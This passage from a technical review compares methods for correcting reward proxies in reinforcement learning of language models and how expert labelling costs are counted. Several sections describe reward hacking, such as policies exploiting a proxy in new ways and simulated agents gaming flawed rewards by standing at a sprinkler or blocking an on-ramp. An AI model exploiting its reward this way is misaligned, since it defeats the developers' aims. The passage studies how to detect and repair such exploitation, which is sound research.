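*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for critiques. A large Qwen3 model criticised answers from the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which then tried again with the critique in its prompt. Since users want a good answer the first time, the researchers tested two ways of improving the policy's first attempts.

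The first is *self-distillation*. The optimiser makes the policy more likely to give its revised answer in response to the original prompt, without the critique. The advantage of a revision y′ᵢ is its reward minus the average reward of the N first attempts y₁, …, y_N:

$$A_i = R(y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(y_j)$$

Using the revisions' average reward as the baseline, as GRPO normally would, can remove the training signal. If a revision is correct 95% of the time, all eight revisions in a group will be correct in 66% of groups. Every advantage in those groups would be zero, even if most of the first attempts were wrong. Comparing the revisions with the first attempts avoids this.

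In the second method, *feedback modelling*, the policy trains on rewards and also learns to predict the critique of its own answer. The table shows the quality of first attempts after training. The last two rows are scores from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with critiques shown | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
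| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Showing the policy critiques between attempts, without training on them, barely improved its first attempts on most tests, so the gains come from training on what the policy could do with the critiques. Self-distillation did much worse on the puzzles and mathematics when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

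Song and colleagues' methods don't save expert judgements, because they need a critic's comments throughout training and a reward for every attempt. But they would fit well with a proxy trained on grading traces, which already writes a critique of every story. Ye and Benton use only the score from each critique. The policy could revise its stories in response to the critiques, or learn to predict them, which would take more computation but no additional expert samples. However, the policy would then also learn from the proxy's mistaken critiques.

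### Reusing a repaired proxy

When Ye and Benton trained fresh policies with the proxies from full-trace distillation, only the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap.

A repaired proxy can be reused for several training runs. If a developer wants to try another learning rate or set of prompts, each new run needs only enough expert scores to check the result.

The second-round proxies had learned from more gradings than the first-round proxies, and some of those gradings were of stories from a partly trained policy. Either difference could explain the improvement. Bai and colleagues' comparison, which kept the number of labels equal, favours the second explanation. To test it here, researchers could train a first-round proxy on as many gradings as the second-round proxy received, using only stories from the untrained policy.

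A new policy may also learn to exploit the proxy in different ways from the policy whose outputs the expert graded. This can happen even when the two runs differ only in their random seed, and the expert has corrected the proxy only for the exploits that appeared in the original run. One or two successful retraining runs can't rule out new exploits, so the first few hundred steps of a new run still need checks.

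### Learning a correction to a given reward

Full-trace distillation replaces the proxy's whole way of grading. If the original reward is mostly right, it may be more efficient to keep it and learn only where it goes wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) developed a method for this, preference-based reward repair, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They tested it on simulated control tasks, where the policy is a small network that chooses actions and the proxy is a hand-written formula. The expert compares two *trajectories*, each a record of everything the policy did in one attempt at the task.

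The corrected reward is the original formula plus a correction g, which a neural network learns from the expert's preferences. If D₊ is the set of pairs that the original formula already ranks as the expert does, and D₋ is the set of all other pairs, the training minimises

$$L(g) = L_{\mathrm{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D_+|}\sum_{D_+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D_-|}\sum_{D_-} g(\tau_{\mathrm{preferred}})^2$$

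where g(τ) is the total correction over a trajectory τ. The first term is the usual loss for learning from preferences, and it falls as the corrected reward ranks more pairs correctly. The second keeps the correction close to zero wherever the formula was already right. The third comes into play where the formula was wrong, and keeps the correction close to zero for the trajectory that the expert preferred.

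Suppose the formula gives trajectory A a total of 10 and B a total of 6, but the expert prefers B. Lowering A by 5 or raising B by 5 would put B ahead by one point, so the first term is the same for both changes. The third term penalises only raising B, so the method lowers A. This assumes that a faulty reward usually overrates bad behaviour, which is how most reward hacking happens. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as preferences accumulate, so the method can still raise a reward that was too low.

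In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and has the expert compare its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, for example one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The contrast exposes what the trained policy is doing wrong, even if the reference policy isn't good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect k trajectories from each policy and compare every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, so each round takes k² preferences.

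| Task | Fault in the given reward | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Standing at the sprinkler counts as watering | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

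An artificial case shows why the method can be fast. Suppose a policy has 100 possible actions, and the formula gives the highest reward to a bad action and the second-highest to the best action. If the reference policy chooses something better than the bad action, a single comparison lowers the bad action's reward and the policy switches to the best action. If pairs were chosen at random, it would take 50 comparisons on average for the bad action to come up.

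The repair can also stop too early for the same reason. If the formula's second choice is better than the reference policy's action but not the best available, the expert's preference agrees with the formula and nothing changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions about the preferences, the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, which is much weaker than a guarantee that it is the best.

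After two updates, the method did better than its competitors on every task except traffic, where it matched a reward learned entirely from preferences. Over nine random seeds, no competitor was significantly better on any task once the expert had begun to give preferences. In the tomato task, a competing method that compared only trajectories from its own policy learned to value the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler and never searched for the others.

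The new loss was also necessary. With the ordinary preference loss alone, the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did, and the trained policy copied that behaviour. The quality of the reference policy mattered little, since even a randomly initialised one worked about as well. But a randomly initialised reward could not be repaired in the tomato task, so the method depends on starting with a reward that is at least partly correct.

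All the preferences came from a simulated expert that used the true reward. Doubling the noise in the expert's rankings made the results in the tomato task worse. With the doubled noise, a pair that the expert had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used the repaired rewards to train new policies for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the results stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, the results eventually got worse, and the researchers advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used in the repair. A repaired reward is therefore reliable only for about the length of training whose results the expert has seen. The same probably applies to a language model's proxy.

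For stories, the corresponding method would keep the proxy's original score and add a learned correction. Since the correction starts at zero and stays small where the two judges agree, it might avoid the harm that a small first batch does to full-trace distillation. Comparing with a reference policy would also be easy, because the untrained policy can always write more stories. But if the correction came from a network that returns only a number, it would probably be as easy to exploit as the score-only proxy. A safer version would have the proxy write a critique before adjusting the score.

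## Counting expert samples and comparing methods

Ye and Benton summarize each method by the share of the gap it recovers and by how many times fewer expert samples it uses than direct training on expert scores. For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 50 times fewer samples. Fine-tuning recovered 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with three times fewer. Before relying on these multipliers, a developer should know which samples they include and what performance the larger number of samples would have produced.

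### Reconstructing the totals

The run with shared story rubrics took about 3,000 expert samples. Fifty times that is 150,000, which fits the description of the ceiling run as on the order of 100,000. Dividing 150,000 by the other two multipliers gives 7,500 and 50,000. Ye and Benton don't state how many updates the fine-tuning runs had, but the published batch sizes produce exactly these totals if each run had three:

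- Ultra-light: 3,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 7,500
- Heavy: 20,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 50,000

For plans, a ceiling run of 100,000 samples fits best. The table combines the reported results with these reconstructed totals.

| Method | Gap recovered | Expert samples | Times fewer than the ceiling run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, shared rubrics | 35% | 3,000 | 50 |
| Stories, examples for each topic | 35% | 5,000 | 30 |
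| Stories, ultra-light fine-tuning | 80% | 7,500 | 20 |
| Stories, light fine-tuning | 80% | 22,500 | 7 |
| Stories, heavy fine-tuning | 100% | 50,000 | 3 |
| Plans, shared rubrics | 35% | 3,300 | 30 |
| Plans, light fine-tuning | 100% | 10,000 | 10 |

The totals also suggest how long the story runs lasted. At 64 scores per step, 150,000 samples cover about 2,340 steps of direct training. The heavy fine-tuning run had an update every 800 steps, so with three updates it must have passed step 2,400, and it would have reached 3,200 if the last interval was complete. So although the policy that matched the ceiling needed a third of the ceiling policy's expert samples, it probably trained for longer and used more computation.

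### Where the samples went

Expert samples are used to correct the proxy, choose among candidate proxies, check whether to stop, and evaluate the final policy. The rubric run used very few for correction. Each rubric draws on ten critiques, so 20 candidate rubrics need between 10 and 200 critiques, depending on how many stories they share. The table adds up the samples needed for four updates under the published settings, assuming a run of 600 steps.

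| Purpose | Setting | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rubrics | 10 critiques per rubric, 20 rubrics per update | 40–800 |
| Choosing rubrics | 800 outputs per update | 3,200 |
| Stopping checks | 100 outputs every 50 steps | 1,200 |
| Total | | 4,440–5,200 |

Choosing and checking take at least 85% of this budget, and Ye and Benton confirm that they used most of their samples this way. But the total is well above the 3,000 samples they report, since choosing rubrics alone took 3,200.

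The most likely explanation is that later rounds reused stored gradings, so the expert graded fewer than 800 new validation outputs in some of them. Without reuse, the rubrics would have needed about 30 times fewer samples than the ceiling run, rather than 50 times fewer. A drawback of reuse is that the stored gradings are of stories written by earlier versions of the policy. Also, outputs from a stopping check help to measure advantage correlation only if the check included several outputs for the same prompt.

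The settings for plans give a count closer to the reported total. Three rounds with 960 validation outputs each take 2,880 samples, which leaves about 400 for critiques and checks. That is enough for only about 200 training steps unless some samples were used twice. In the story runs with separate examples for each topic, two gradings for each of 500 topics make 1,000 samples per round. Four rounds would take 4,000 samples, or 5,000 if an initial set was collected before four updates. All of these samples went into the proxy's prompts.

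A developer could save many samples by using fewer prompts to choose rubrics. With 50 prompts, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best three of 20 candidates average about 0.145 above the mean. With 12 prompts, the standard error is about 0.06, and the expected advantage is still 0.13. Choosing rubrics for four updates would then take 768 samples instead of 3,200. The advantage would actually fall somewhat further, since a rubric may suit some topics better than others and 12 topics are a small sample.

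Stopping earlier would save more samples. Almost all of the improvement from rubrics came before the second update, so most of the 3,000 samples went to rounds that added little. One update with 192 validation outputs, 200 critiques and six stopping checks would take about 1,000 samples. If it achieved nearly the same 35%, the multiplier would be about 150. The total number of samples used in a run can therefore be much larger than the number needed to reach its best result.

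The fine-tuning totals have the opposite problem. The published batches account for all 7,500 and 50,000 samples and leave none for checks. But Ye and Benton measured expert reward throughout these runs and cut some short when training became unstable. A developer who scored 100 outputs every 50 steps during a 2,000-step run would need another 4,000 samples. The ultra-light method would then use 13 times fewer samples than the ceiling run, not 20. The developer could rely on the update batches instead, but could then check for problems only every 500 steps.

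Final evaluation takes relatively few expert samples. If single story scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, one score for each of the 150 evaluation prompts gives an average with a standard error of 0.9 points. These 150 samples are only 2% of a budget of 7,500, but they would be 15% of a budget of 1,000.

### Comparing at equal performance

The main fault in the multipliers is that most of them compare the number of samples used for a partial result with the number used for a complete one. "50 times fewer" compares the 3,000 samples that recovered 35% of the gap with the 150,000 that direct training used to recover all of it. Direct training must have passed 35% long before it reached 100%, so the 3,000 should be compared with the number of samples it had used when it reached 35%. Only the threefold reduction for stories and the tenfold reduction for plans come from an *equal-performance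 comparison*, which counts the expert samples each method needs to reach the same performance.

In their text, Ye and Benton report the result of direct training only at the end of the run. A learning curve would show how well it performed with fewer expert samples. Drawing one requires no additional scoring, because the expert already scores every output in that run, and the average score at each step gives a point on the curve.

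To see how much the curve could change, suppose that the gain from n expert samples is

$$g(n) = 39\left(\frac{n}{150{,}000}\right)^{a}$$

If a is 1, every sample adds the same amount. If a is smaller, the early samples add more than the later ones. Direct training then recovers a share P of the gap after 150,000 × P^(1/a) samples. For a method that recovers the same share with m samples, the equal-performance multiplier is

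$$\frac{150{,}000}{m}\,P^{1/a}$$

| Method for stories | Reported multiplier | a = 1 | a = 1/2 | a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rubrics (35%) | 50 | 17.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Ultra-light fine-tuning (80%) | 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Heavy fine-tuning (100%) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reported figures make rubrics look two and a half times as efficient as ultra-light fine-tuning. If the learning curve is steady, the two are about equal, and if it flattens, fine-tuning is clearly better. If the curve starts slowly and steepens later, the multiplier for rubrics would be closer to 50. It could exceed 50 only if direct training needed more expert samples to recover 35% than to recover everything.

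Even a full learning curve might overstate the advantage of the proxy methods. A developer with only 18,000 expert scores for direct training could raise the learning rate or train several times on each scored output, rather than stop a longer run after 18,000 samples. The comparison is fairest when researchers tune direct training separately for each budget. The result also depends on when the ceiling run levels off. If expert reward had almost reached its final level after 100,000 samples, heavy fine-tuning would reduce the number of expert samples needed by a factor of two rather than three.

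For plans, the uncorrected proxy recovered 39% of the gap using expert samples only for stopping checks. The method with rubrics used more expert samples and recovered slightly less, so it should be compared with the uncorrected proxy rather than described as using "30 times fewer" samples than direct training.

Asghari and colleagues made their measured comparison at equal win rate, so their tenfold saving doesn't have this fault. But comparing at equal performance is not enough if researchers count the wrong thing. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report their 20% figure at equal performance, but it counts prompts instead of judgements.

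### A worked decision

A developer chooses between methods by comparing what each additional point of expert reward costs. Suppose an expert takes 30 minutes to judge a story and earns $100 an hour, so each sample costs $50. The last column of the table gives the additional cost per additional point compared with the row above or, for rubrics, with the untrained policy.

| Method for stories | Expert hours | Cost | Gain | Cost per additional point |
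|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rubrics | 1,500 | $150,000 | 13.7 points | $11,000 |
| Ultra-light fine-tuning | 3,750 | $375,000 | 31.2 points | $13,000 |
| Heavy fine-tuning | 25,000 | $2.5 million | 39 points | $270,000 |
| Direct training | 75,000 | $7.5 million | 39 points | no gain |

If a point is worth $50,000 to the developer, ultra-light fine-tuning is the best choice, as it is for any value between about $13,000 and $270,000. Rubrics are best only if a point is worth between about $11,000 and $13,000. They make more sense for a developer who can't afford $375,000 or whose experts don't have 3,750 hours to give.

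A developer who starts with rubrics and later moves to ultra-light fine-tuning can reuse the 3,000 gradings from the rubric run, which are as many as the first batch in ultra-light fine-tuning. They would be less varied, because most of them concern only 50 topics instead of 500.

The $270,000 figure is much less certain than the other two because it depends on a 7.8-point difference between methods that Ye and Benton ran only once or twice. If the results of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for this difference is 2.3 to 13.3 points, and an additional point would cost between $160,000 and $920,000. Even the lower figure is 12 times the cost per point of moving from rubrics to ultra-light fine-tuning, so the uncertainty doesn't change the decision for most developers.

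At the same price per sample, light fine-tuning for plans would cost about $500,000 and gain 18 points. Training on the uncorrected proxy, with six checks of 100 outputs, would cost $30,000 and gain 7. The extra 11 points from light fine-tuning would cost about $43,000 each. Rubrics would cost $165,000 and gain 6.3 points, so they would never be the best choice, because the uncorrected proxy gains more for less money. Judging a plan properly would probably take longer than judging a story, which would raise all of these costs except computing. A point for plans also isn't worth the same as a point for stories, because the two experts use different scales.

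### Costs that the count leaves out

The example assigns the same cost to every expert sample, but a score can take much less time than a critique. Direct training, stopping checks and choosing among rubrics need only scores. Full-trace distillation needs a critique of every output. Suppose a score alone takes ten minutes and costs about $17, while a critique with a score still costs $50.

| Method for stories | Critiques | Scores alone | Cost |
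|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rubrics | 40–800 | 2,200–2,960 | $51,000–77,000 |
| Ultra-light fine-tuning | 7,500 | 0 | $375,000 |
| Heavy fine-tuning | 50,000 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Direct training | 0 | 150,000 | $2.5 million |

Rubrics now cost at most $5,600 per point, and the step from rubrics to ultra-light fine-tuning costs at least $17,000. Heavy fine-tuning no longer saves money, because it uses a third as many samples, each at three times the price. For plans, using a tenth as many samples cuts the cost by a factor of about 3.3.

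All of Opus 4.1's scores followed a critique, but these figures treat a quick score without one as equally good. A person who skips the critique may give noisier scores, and a policy trained on them may not reach the same ceiling. Researchers could measure the difference by having people score some stories twice, once quickly and once after writing a critique.

Writing the rubrics is also expert work, but the sample count excludes it. Four updates with 20 candidates each require 80 rubrics. At four hours per rubric, a person would need 320 hours to write them, which would add $32,000 to a bill of $51,000 to $77,000.

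Failed attempts can use more gradings than the successful run. If a developer tries three learning rates with ultra-light fine-tuning, all three runs can share the first 3,000 gradings, because the untrained policy wrote the stories being graded. Each run then needs 4,500 gradings of its own, which brings the total to 16,500. Direct training runs can't share gradings this way, because nearly all of them are for outputs of a policy that has already begun to change, so three full runs would need 450,000. With tuning counted, direct training needs 27 times as many gradings as ultra-light fine-tuning, up from 20 times for a single run.

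The label count should also include the comparisons used to choose the best saved version of a policy. Asghari and colleagues chose the final offline policy from about 20 saved versions by comparing each with the original on 1,000 prompts. Their label count leaves out these roughly 20,000 comparisons, which are as many as their efficient algorithm needed for training. Including them would increase the offline baseline's label count and make the reported saving slightly larger.

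The computation for the proxy is cheap by comparison. In a 600-step story run with rubrics, the proxy grades each of 64 stories six times at every step. Testing candidate rubrics brings the total to about 294,000 grades, which would cost about $4,400 at 3,000 tokens per grade and $5 per million tokens. The conclusion could change if the proxy were a large model that reasoned at length, or if experts charged little for a quick judgement.

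### Mixing cheap and costly labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between many cheap judgements and a few good ones. Their tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. A correct label cost one imaginary dollar, and a label from a small language model cost ten cents. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and tried different splits of each budget.

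The best choice of labels depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the model would have learned little from the few correct labels that money could buy. From $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. From about $1,000, the model could learn nearly everything from correct labels, and cheap ones were no longer worth buying.

The next table shows average accuracy on three tasks, with standard deviations over three random seeds. In the third column, the model also saw two labelled examples in its prompt. The boundary between the ranges differs slightly from the one above because the earlier result averages five tasks.

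| Budget | Accuracy with fine-tuning | With two examples in the prompt | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% ± 3 | 63% ± 7 | 100% |
| $65 | 70% ± 2 | 75% ± 2 | 100% |
| $257 | 77% ± 2 | 77% ± 3 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% ± 2 | 84% ± 1 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% ± 1 | 88% ± 1 | 0% |

The last column gives shares of the number of labels, not of the budget. With a budget of $257, a 90% share means about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, so each kind takes roughly half the money. With a budget of $1,025, the cheap labels take only about 4% of the money.

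The table covers several budgets, so a reader can compare the two methods at equal performance. The model reached 75% for $65 with examples in the prompt, and would have needed about $174 without them, or 2.7 times as much, if accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget. At 77%, the examples save nothing. A single multiplier would hide this difference, though neither figure is precise because the standard deviations are 2 or 3 points.

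Mallen and Belrose count validation labels as part of the budget, which many studies don't. But they leave out the 8,000 correct labels per task on which they first trained the small model. At a dollar each, these would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model represents cheap human labour, but a developer who used such a model would have to pay for its training. Finding the best division of each budget also requires trying many divisions, which a developer with one budget can't do.

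The results cover only tasks with two possible answers, and Mallen and Belrose expect additional difficulties in reinforcement learning. Their cheap labels also stay equally unreliable throughout, while a proxy improves as experts correct it. Still, the best method for training a policy may depend on the budget in the same way, with rubrics working better at 1,000 samples and fine-tuning at 7,500. Since fine-tuning on a small batch makes the proxy worse, there should be a budget below which rubrics work better, but nobody has measured it.

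Later work on text classification found a similar switch. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested how many labels a simple model needs to sort news in African languages by topic. The model reached 90–95% of its final performance with 400 to 800 labels per language. When existing labelled news in other African languages was added, the first 25 to 100 labels gave the accuracy that would otherwise take several times as many. Beyond a few hundred labels, the added data reduced accuracy.

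The same paper compares its simple model with an earlier result from a large language model, which reached about 93% of full performance with ten examples per topic. The choice is then between 40 labels with a powerful processor and 400 labels with a laptop. If the labels come from a scarce expert, the processor would be far cheaper than the extra labels. However, each percentage is relative to that model's own full performance, so the two percentages don't show that the models were equally accurate.

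Adding more cheap labels doesn't always make up for their lower quality. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four models on 1,497 tweets with either human labels or labels from a language model. Human labels led to F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, that were 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher. With 7.6 times as many machine labels, the difference shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so they are a bargain for anyone who can accept the lower score. This price excludes the work of establishing the right answers for the 1,000 tweets that the researchers used to choose the labelling model.

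Cheap labels must also save more than they cost. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), language models label the easier items and experts label the rest, with a statistical guarantee that the overall error stays below a chosen limit. GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels, Claude alone about 8%, and a system that chose between the two models for each item about 42%. These figures treat the models' labels as free. The paper also prices a GPT-4o label at 0.25 and a Claude label at 0.075, relative to 1 for an expert label. If GPT-4o first labelled every item at that price, the total cost would be 11% higher than using experts alone, despite the 14% saving in expert labels. The paper therefore includes a separate version of the method that minimises total cost.

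### What to report

Sometimes a multiplier doesn't exist, because one of the two methods never reaches the other's performance. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) handles this case well. It tests whether using a language model's probabilities, rather than just its chosen labels, reduces the human annotation needed for a regression. Each estimated saving has a 95% interval, and some savings are negative. At the largest budgets, the method using probabilities was more accurate than the method using only labels was at any budget tested. The paper leaves the saving blank for those budgets and notes that a blank doesn't mean zero.

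Research on proxies could adopt similar rules:

1. **Itemise the samples.** List separately the expert samples for corrections, choosing among proxies, stopping checks and final evaluation. State how many samples served more than one purpose, and how many updates the run had.
2. **Separate scores from critiques.** Give the number of each and, with human experts, the average time per judgement. Readers can then apply their own prices.
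3. **Show performance at several budgets.** An ultra-light run with three updates passes through 3,000, 4,500, 6,000 and 7,500 samples, so the best expert reward before each update already gives four points. The same graph should include direct expert training and the uncorrected proxy, with the number of samples on a logarithmic axis.
4. **Calculate multipliers only at equal performance.** If one method never reaches the other's level, leave the multiplier out and report the two results.
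5. **Repeat the whole procedure.** Several runs with different random seeds should each draw their own expert samples. The cybersecurity study used one fixed subset of machine labels for all its seeds, so its reported variation excludes the luck of that draw.
6. **Give an interval for the multiplier as well as for performance.** If the true recovery of ultra-light fine-tuning lies between 75% and 85%, and direct training follows the curve with a = 1/2, the equal-performance multiplier lies between 11 and 14. Uncertainty about the curve itself would widen this range.
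7. **Describe the work outside the count.** This includes rubric writing, abandoned runs, the choice of hyperparameters and the computation for the proxy.
8. **Explain how each run ended.** Report the number of training steps and the stopping rule, and give the number of samples used when the best result first appeared as well as the total at the end.
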